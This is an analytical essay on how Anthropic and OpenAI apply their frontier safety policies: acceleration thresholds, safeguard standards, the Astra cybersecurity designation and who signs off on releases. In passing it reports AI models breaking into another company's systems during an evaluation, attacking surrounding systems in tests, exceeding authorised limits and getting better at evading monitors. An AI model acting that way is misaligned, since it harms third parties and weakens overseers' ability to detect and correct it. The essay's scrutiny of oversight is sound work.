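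METR later read both the public and private versions of that report. Using Anthropic's unpublished numbers, it calculated a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a month before publishing the report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

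Anthropic's sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But "less than a factor of 2" would also describe a speed-up of 1.2, so readers could not tell that the estimate was within 2 per cent of Anthropic's threshold. The uncertainty in any such estimate is far greater than 0.03, so the figure gave no grounds for confidence that Anthropic was still below the threshold. Anthropic could have given readers a much more accurate picture by publishing "about 2, and we cannot tell which side", which would have revealed little about how it trains its models.

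Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the pace of research against different baselines. According to the description of the August report in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI assistance. METR's ratio compares the present pace with the past pace. With a ratio of 1.97 and the 80 per cent share, AI would make research about 1.65 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI had not doubled its pace, even if research was moving almost exactly twice as fast as in the past. The current criterion uses the comparison with the past.

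Estimates of the speed-up kept rising through the autumn. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. On 2 November Anthropic amended the registration statement for its planned sale of shares. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the company told investors it might soon reach the threshold, based on internal estimates and its expectations of future models. Anthropic had not yet determined that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

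METR's assessment came out three days later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that the threshold was not met. The next day it amended the registration statement again. Rodriguez reports that in this amendment the company said it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

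The system card and the filing appeared a day apart with opposite answers. One explanation is that different people were finishing two long documents while the company was changing its mind, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. A less likely one is that the card dealt with the abilities of Mythos 5.2 while the filing dealt with the company's overall pace, including unreleased models. That division would make sense if the threshold depended only on what a given model can do, but an expected doubling has always counted under the criterion, so the forecasts were as relevant on 9 November as on 10 November.

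The word "expected" probably made the difference. On past data alone, the best public estimate was still slightly under 2. But a company that expects its next models to speed up research further can reach 2 without any new measurement, and Anthropic had three unreleased models to base such a forecast on. Experts have found this pace hard to predict. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and now says he was seriously wrong. Forecasts that Anthropic will stay below 2 have no better track record than forecasts that it will reach 2.

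Anthropic has commercial reasons both to admit and to deny that it has reached the threshold. Its most recent valuation, announced in May, was $965 billion, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) calculates that the share price in the 10 November filing could raise that to about $1.02 trillion. Investors who read that a safety threshold has been reached learn of possible delays and costs, but also that Anthropic's models are good enough to speed up their own development. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company describes "closing the loop" in this way as central to its business and says it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company can also be sued for leaving a known risk out of a share prospectus, whereas an optimistic sentence in a voluntary safety report carries less legal danger. This may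 be one reason why the plainest statement about the threshold appeared in the filing, but stronger evidence would equally explain the timing.

### After the determination

Anthropic has disclosed no automatic step triggered by crossing the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company said in the filing only that it was evaluating the implications. It had released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 the day before, and in the same filing it set a price range for its shares.

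The policy attaches measures to this threshold. Before its research doubles in pace, Anthropic plans to have security strong enough to keep the world's best-resourced attackers from stealing its models, and to monitor what happens inside its own AI development. Anthropic lists these as "planned mitigations", separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Outsiders can therefore infer from the determination that the company should by now have these protections, but not whether it does.

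According to 杨, Anthropic said in the filing of 2 November that it had no plan under which Claude could safely design and build later frontier models without meaningful human supervision and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. But Mowshowitz interprets the original filing, from October, to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the rest of the industry to slow down too.

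On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace, its position against the policy, and new steps on safety and security. Anthropic stated its position in the filing five days later. To explain that position, an analysis would need to include Anthropic's baseline period, how it treats jumps from larger training runs, and the forecast that took the figure from just under 2 to across the threshold.

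## Applying the safeguard requirements after a threshold is crossed

After a company decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it still has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. It can usually confirm that a safeguard exists, but it is harder to establish that the safeguard is sufficient. How much people can disagree about this depends largely on how the company wrote the requirement.

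### Three ways to write a requirement

The simplest requirement is a list of controls. To secure High models, OpenAI lists practices such as multi-factor authentication for employees, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, and staff on call day and night to respond to incidents. An auditor can check these from records, and two auditors should agree on whether they are in place. But a company can have every control on a list and still be open to an attack that the list does not cover.

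A company can instead commit to a result and choose the means later. Anthropic did this in its 2025 policy with the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Under the Deployment Standard, its safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Under the Security Standard, the company had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the model's weights. Anthropic specified that the Security Standard covered criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic and roughly ten other groups with state-level resources, because the company expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to what the excluded attackers could already do.

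OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice. The framework sets out a procedure but no limit on the remaining risk. Staff identify each plausible way the harm could occur and choose safeguards against it. For each safeguard, they choose how to measure its effectiveness and set a minimum result. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model can refuse every question in a test and still comply when a user keeps rephrasing the request.

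Whether safeguards are sufficient also depends on other companies. When OpenAI's committee reviews the safeguards, it considers the risk already posed by rivals' models. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Safeguards that were insufficient could therefore become sufficient without any change to OpenAI's model.

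The third form is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. Whoever writes a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. OpenAI's framework already contains the beginnings of a safety case. For every plausible way a malicious user could cause severe harm, the company must establish at least one of three claims: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, OpenAI will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or the people with access will not use the model to cause that harm.

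### One ASL-3 requirement, item by item

Most real requirements mix these forms. For example, the third of the seven criteria in the ASL-3 Deployment Standard concerned red-teaming. It required Anthropic to run tests showing that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that, compared with other available tools, would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophic harm.

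| Part of the requirement | What a reader could confirm | What Anthropic had to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct red-teaming | Dates, hours and number of testers | That this was enough testing |
| Realistic access and resources | The testers' accounts, tools and budgets | That real attackers would not have more |
| "Highly unlikely" to succeed "consistently" | How many attempts succeeded | That the rate would hold for attacks nobody had tried |
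| "Greatly increases" the ability to do harm | Which other tools the testers used for comparison | How much extra help counts as a great increase |

Anthropic deliberately set no number of hours and no pass mark. According to a footnote, a principled pass mark would depend on other safeguards, such as how quickly the company can respond when someone finds a way around the model's refusals. If attackers make 100 attempts a day, a weakness that works in 1 per cent of attempts and is fixed after a day allows one successful attack on average. A weakness that works in only 0.1 per cent of attempts but takes 30 days to fix allows three. With a pass mark of 0.5 per cent, the first system would fail and the second would pass, even though the second allows more successful attacks.

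Without a pass mark, though, even a perfect result needs interpretation. If testers make 50 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, which would give an attacker who tried 20 times about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. People could disagree about whether that attacker is "highly unlikely" to succeed "consistently".

The most exact figure in the ASL-3 standards is for staffing. Anthropic expected the Security Standard to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or "security-adjacent" tasks. A reader with a staff list could check this, but would have to judge which jobs are security-adjacent, and the staffing level would not show whether the security work had succeeded.

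If Anthropic could not meet a standard straight away, it could use faster or simpler interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance", such as switching to a less capable model for one subject. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete the weights. A company that has committed to a result rather than a strict list of safeguards can substitute one safeguard for another. It then has to show that a hastily chosen measure is as good as the standard, even though the standard has no pass mark.

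### OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels

For cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework pairs each capability threshold with its own requirements:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and build working attacks on them in many hardened critical systems, without human help |
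| Or | Remove those bottlenecks by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Have security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

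Safeguards against misalignment deal with harm that a model might do on its own initiative, with no malicious user involved.

The High column refers to standards that OpenAI illustrates in an appendix, but there is no such appendix for Critical. The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate standards, which it could do quickly on paper. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so written standards alone don't satisfy the whole framework. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not published the update when Astra reached that level.

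### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics said that the safeguards against misalignment were missing. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said the model had not demonstrated this autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports both positions in Fortune.

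The two sides were relying on different columns of the same table. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column describing the risk, where OpenAI warns that a model that has long-range autonomy and could bypass technical safeguards might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Under the safeguards column, which does not mention autonomy, OpenAI must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment.

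The table gives some support to OpenAI's reading. Its entries for biology and self-improvement contain neither the sentence about autonomy nor the requirement for misalignment safeguards, so OpenAI probably added the requirement to address the risk described in that sentence. OpenAI also refers to the safeguards as "guidelines" in the column's heading.

A second table is much harder to reconcile with that reading. In its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI commits to a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. The tracked categories include biology, where the disputed sentence does not appear. A High rating therefore triggers the report regardless of the model's autonomy.

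The appendix suggests that low autonomy is a way to meet the requirement rather than an exemption from it. OpenAI can show that it has dealt with misalignment by arguing, for example, that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm by itself, with evaluations of long-range autonomy as evidence. OpenAI could therefore have met the requirement for GPT-5.3-Codex by writing a report that made and supported this claim.

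Under the critics' reading, OpenAI must show that a model lacks autonomy, which requires tests capable of detecting it. OpenAI reads the framework as creating no obligation until a model demonstrates autonomy, so weak testing benefits the company. The critics' reading fits the text better, but the framework does not define "large-scale", so a company could also dispute whether its internal use had reached that scale.

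In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and that the safeguards were therefore required even on OpenAI's reading. Several experts said the models appeared to have reached Critical. Johnson agreed that this was the plain reading, but said the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute because it might require the model to exploit a more serious class of flaw than it had. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was conducting a review. On 7 August, it repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at High.

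### Astra in August 2026

That same day, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Its framework has no specific rule for this situation. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, the company would act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI's closest equivalent is a passage that requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached or "are forecasted to reach" Critical, whether or not the company plans to release them.

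OpenAI tightened its security requirements and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. But the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until standards exist, and OpenAI let work that met the new requirements continue. This was arguably more than the framework required, because OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. It was less than required if a model should be treated as Critical until that level is ruled out.

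On 18 August, OpenAI described its progress in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had written the new requirements over the preceding weeks. Some Astra training and testing now met them, but a significant number of projects were still on hold. The company was moving safety and alignment work to the approved environments first. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

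The cybersecurity threshold was only one reason for these pauses. OpenAI links the two-week stop to the July incident, which did not involve Astra. The company reported that the measures brought great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computation it covered. Cheaper measures could have made OpenAI look cautious, which suggests that appearance was not its only aim.

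OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for it. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

### The designation and the release

In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI gave some of its evidence for placing Astra at Critical. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that material from the test had been in Astra's training data. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

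Two systems do not clearly count as "many". OpenAI may have had other evidence it chose not to publish, and the framework allows for holistic judgement. Here the company used its discretion cautiously, accepting a designation that it could have disputed on its wording, as it had disputed the requirement for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI announced its verdict on the safeguards in the same post. It believed that they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. It had divided that risk into two paths, misuse by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model itself, and published some evidence for each:

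| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prohibited cyber requests from users trying to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task | 56% | 0% |

The second test used simulated systems without the cyber safeguards that apply in normal use, so the 56 per cent is not a rate for ordinary customers. The improvements are large, but OpenAI's procedure calls for a minimum result for each safeguard, and *Path to Astra* does not include those minimums. Readers can see that Astra refuses more often than its predecessor, but not whether 91.5 per cent was well above the required rate, just above it, or the result someone later used to set the requirement.

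Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, although the company regards sales to businesses defending themselves against attacks as a critical source of revenue. It would widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. OpenAI warned ordinary users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

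### What the framework dictated

| Step | What the framework fixed in advance | What OpenAI decided at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | Testing before release, and extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical | To announce the result early, and which safeguards to add |
| August: some Astra work stops | A halt in developing a Critical model until standards exist | To stop only the work that did not meet its new requirements |
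| August: reinforcement learning stops | No specific rule | How long to stop, which runs to hold back and when to restart |
| 1 September: OpenAI designates Astra Critical | The wording of the threshold | Whether the evidence fitted words such as "many" and "hardened" |
| 1 September: OpenAI finds the safeguards sufficient | The phrase "sufficiently minimize" | What the phrase means for a Critical model |
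| September: limited release | Access for trusted users only, as one possible safeguard | Who gets access, and how quickly it widens |

The framework set most of the questions OpenAI had to ask but left most of the answers to the company's judgement. Without it, OpenAI might not have had to rate Astra, and a public rating of Critical made it hard to release the model as an ordinary product. However, OpenAI wrote the standards for a Critical model in the same weeks it was trying to meet them. The people writing them would have known which safeguards they could build by the release date, and this very likely influenced the standards they set.

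The alternative was to follow a standard written in April 2025, which might have been worse. It would have described protections for a kind of model that did not yet exist, without the lessons of July. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach broader than its framework. It could still have published the Critical standard before announcing that Astra met it, even if only by a few days, so that outsiders could object to the standard without knowing the result.

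### Safety cases for training

The most obvious gap in the April 2025 framework was training. Apart from security controls, its requirements for a High model in cybersecurity apply only to external deployment and large-scale internal deployment, so a company could have met them all and still left a dangerous model unmonitored during an experiment. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and the training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

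On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a different approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that it could soon make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn these guidelines into rules.

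The safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November have different priorities at each stage. During research, the main aim is to keep the model contained. Once employees use it, OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and close monitoring. Once customers use it, the company also has to guard against large-scale misuse.

According to its statement of 9 September, OpenAI had already required an alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal use. Critics had found a safeguard missing at the same stage for GPT-5.3-Codex. A compulsory evaluation avoids part of that dispute, because the company does not first have to decide whether the model is autonomous enough to need one. Anyone with access to the records can check whether the evaluation took place, but the decision to proceed depends on an argument about the results.

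### What an argument captures

An argument can show how one piece of evidence depends on another. The outside assessments that OpenAI arranged in November to complement its safety cases include a good example, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It has divided the question into four claims:

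- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while employees were using them.
- People could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The second and third of these claims depend on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one. A checklist with a separate box for each claim would not show this, since the third box would be ticked however good or bad the detection was. Suppose there is initially a 10 per cent chance that a model has attempted subversion, and the company looks for attempts and finds none. The chance falls to about 1 per cent if the company would detect 90 per cent of models that had made an attempt, but only to about 7 per cent if it would detect 30 per cent of them.

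A safety case also includes the conditions under which it holds. For Astra's advanced cyber abilities, part of the case is presumably that OpenAI knows and trusts the few people who have access to them. As access widens, that claim becomes weaker even if every technical safeguard stays the same. Whoever writes the safety case then has to revise the claim, but a list of technical controls would not show the change.

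New models can also undermine an old argument. Under its framework, OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards and need little new testing. In November, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Both changes weaken the evidence for any claim that OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to talk out of refusals, and adjusted the models in response. Mowshowitz praised the company for reporting these problems plainly, but doubted that its measures would be enough when it mattered most.

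### How an argument can be bent

The person who writes a safety case usually works for the company that wants to release the model, and knows what conclusion is expected. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state of California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development before safety. Such pressure can affect even an honest writer, who may stop looking for objections once the argument seems complete.

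A developer can reach the conclusion it wants by treating safeguards as independent when they are not. Suppose a model's refusals stop 95 per cent of attacks and a separate filter also stops 95 per cent. If the two fail independently, only 0.25 per cent of attacks get through. If the same requests tend to defeat both, up to 5 per cent get through, 20 times as many. Both test results are accurate in either case, so a reader who checked only those results would miss the mistaken assumption of independence. A phrase such as "layers of defence" can hide that assumption.

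A developer can also cite the purpose of its own rule to avoid following it. OpenAI did this when it defended GPT-5.3-Codex, arguing that the safeguards existed to address autonomous models and did not apply because this model had not shown autonomy. Reasoning from purpose is often sensible, and it can keep a company from wasting effort on pointless controls. But it replaces a question that outsiders could check, such as whether a misalignment safeguards report exists, with one that only the company has the evidence to answer.

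It is harder to see when a developer changes its argument because the evidence no longer supports it. OpenAI needs only one of its three claims for each path to harm by misuse, so it can respond to weaker refusals by relying more on monitoring, and to weaker monitoring by relying more on trusted users. Each change may be good engineering, but a series of them may also mean that no result would have persuaded the company to hold the model back. Readers can't tell which is true from a single safety case.

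Anthropic's ASL-3 standard included a partial remedy by requiring the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a deployed system was operating "within the accepted risk range", and to review the system regularly against it. If that evidence doesn't appear, a developer can still revise its argument, but other people can see that the original failed.

OpenAI's proposed industry-wide thresholds would also require sufficient safeguards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the priority at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. GPT-6.2 Astra would already be a difficult case, because someone would have to decide how much better a model may become at evading its monitors before the safeguards stop counting as sufficient.

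## Who signs off, and who may change the rule

At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives decide whether to release a model. Specialists write the assessment and colleagues criticise it, but the critics cannot block a release. The companies differ more in who may change the policy.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Staff | In-house specialists |
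| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Separate internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outsiders |
| Decides | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can intervene | Board, which may reverse a decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve in one special case |
| Approves changes to the policy | Chief executive or designee | Board, after consulting the Trust |

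### The people in the procedure

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on the executives it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can reject its recommendations or decide without it. Short terms bring in fresh views, but a member who keeps opposing releases must be reappointed by the people who wanted those releases in order to stay.

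The board's Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse leadership's decisions. This is a check on the chief executive if directors hear about a problem before the model is released. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations during development and deployment "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the April 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment, so "may" would loosen the requirement if it applied to releases. It could also refer to earlier steps, such as the move from research to employee use, which the framework covers less fully.

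Anthropic gives a large role to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. Staff know whom to ask when a requirement is unclear, but the officer who interprets that requirement also helps decide on the release it might delay. Version 3.0 of the policy includes no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

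The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors, normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They must approve it only when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Any company in a race can make that argument, so it is sensible to require approval from people less involved in the release. However, the executives would usually be the first to judge whether the argument plays a "major role" in the decision. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's log of changes, the trustees gained regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

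The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three internal bodies, including the AGI Safety Council, that might approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. It did not specify which of them would do so for a given model.

### Records of disagreement

OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. But the framework does not require a record of who disagreed, or a public statement when leadership overrules the group.

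At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the internal reviewers' criticisms with the draft Risk Report. The criticisms later go to the board and the trustees, who did not make the decision. Staff with regular clearance can read the full report, but the policy does not guarantee them access to the criticisms.

Employees of both companies can also report breaches of the policy. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, offers more than one recipient, and updates its board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. This process suits an employee who knows that someone skipped a required step, but is less useful to one who thinks the executives followed every step and reached the wrong conclusion, because that is not a breach. Outsiders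 see only the conclusion in the system card, and cannot tell whether the advisers agreed with it or the chief executive overruled them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

A committee that reviews evidence depends on the staff who produce it. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

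On 18 August, OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that the company had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff, and the disagreement is mainly about whether those people still form a team. For the sign-off procedure, it matters more whether someone is still responsible for the whole assessment, and OpenAI says Jain is.

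There are reasonable arguments for either structure. Specialists who work beside the engineers can learn earlier what a model can do, and a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. But specialists inside a product team may find it harder to object to that team's release, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a danger that combines two subjects. About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, so the new arrangement did not prevent a cautious decision. This is weak evidence of how the arrangement will work in the long run, since staff may have done much of the testing before the change.

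### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's executives made another cautious decision in September. Reuters reported (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet "our safety standards".

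No capability threshold required this, because OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and the tests had found a problem with how the model behaved. In the April 2025 framework, alignment matters mainly later, when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

That step could have led to the same result. If OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, like the Astra model before it, the framework required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of the model causing severe harm by itself. OpenAI can support such a finding with one or more of five claims:

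- The model lacks the ability to act autonomously.
- It applies human values consistently.
- It follows instructions consistently.
- People and monitoring systems would catch a harmful action.
- The model lacks the access it would need to do harm.

The reported test results directly undermine the claim about instructions. OpenAI could still have argued that monitoring and restricted access were enough. Another provision requires the case for the safeguards to hold up against any tendency testers have found in the model to undermine them, but someone would have had to decide whether straying beyond authorised limits counted as such a tendency. The framework therefore gave OpenAI good grounds to hold the model back but also left room to argue for release.

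OpenAI probably lost revenue and time because of the decision, so the decision is better evidence of caution than a written promise. According to РБК-Україна, the company also cites its September pause in training and testing its most capable models as a sacrifice made despite competition. But different executives, or the same ones facing a stronger rival, could read the same framework and decide to release.

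### Anthropic's list of its own departures

Executives have the most discretion when they can change the rule itself. When Anthropic made the first major revision to its policy, in October 2024, it also listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the original.

| What Anthropic had done | How it responded |
|---|---|
| Completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
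| Replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy without amending the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether it had to amend it |
| Left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| Did not design the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin | Asked for informal estimates instead |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing elicitation was potentially the most serious of them. One of the techniques, best-of-N, lets a model try a task several times and keeps the best answer. Suppose a model solves a task in 20 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but a test that allows ten will produce at least one correct answer about 89 per cent of the time.

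Anthropic concluded from the list that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better. The late tests support the case for flexibility. The team used the extra days to improve its elicitation, and the three-month schedule had led staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. But the deadline was also useful, because it made a small delay a breach that Anthropic had to explain. Under the six-month interval, the company could have tested nearly three months later with nothing to report.

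In three of the four cases, the response included a change to the rule. If a company amends each rule it breaks, its compliance record will improve even if its practice does not. The list is valuable because it lets readers compare the amendments with the failures that prompted them. Without it, a new policy would look like an ordinary update.

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made another disputed change, narrowing its ASL-3 Security Standard by amending a footnote. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning exceptionally skilled employees working for a government, from the threats it covered. After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised, so Anthropic no longer had to be highly protected against a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model for private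 reasons.

The company explained the change in terms of its threat models. For biological and chemical weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals on almost any request, than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, its main concern was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

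The explanation is coherent, but it depends on estimates that Anthropic did not publish. An employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not undo that, though it might be able to fix a jailbreak. Few employees could carry out such a theft, which makes it less likely but would not reduce the damage.

Anthropic made this change in the same month that it first applied the ASL-3 standards, to Claude Opus 4. A company learns most about whether a standard is sensible when it tries to meet it, so late changes will sometimes be improvements. But that is also when the company has the strongest reason to lower the standard. Anthropic could have made the change easier to trust by publishing its estimate of the insider risk, or by amending the standard well before any model needed it.

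### The end of the pause commitment

Version 3.0, from February 2026, made a much larger change. It dropped what Anthropic had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have had to stop if it could not put the measures in place. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate.

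Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place, and that the change affected future ones. For example, Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt security that could resist theft by states, whereas under the old policy it said it would meet that standard itself. In exchange, it introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which it grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to make them easier just because it is failing to reach them.

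Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave several reasons for the change. He argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence over safety research and policy. He also thought the old policy's requirements were impossible to meet. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build defences against state attackers in that time without stopping development, possibly for years. He thought public targets improve safety work when they are ambitious but achievable, and gave Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks as an example. He doubted the company would have made them so strong without the policy.

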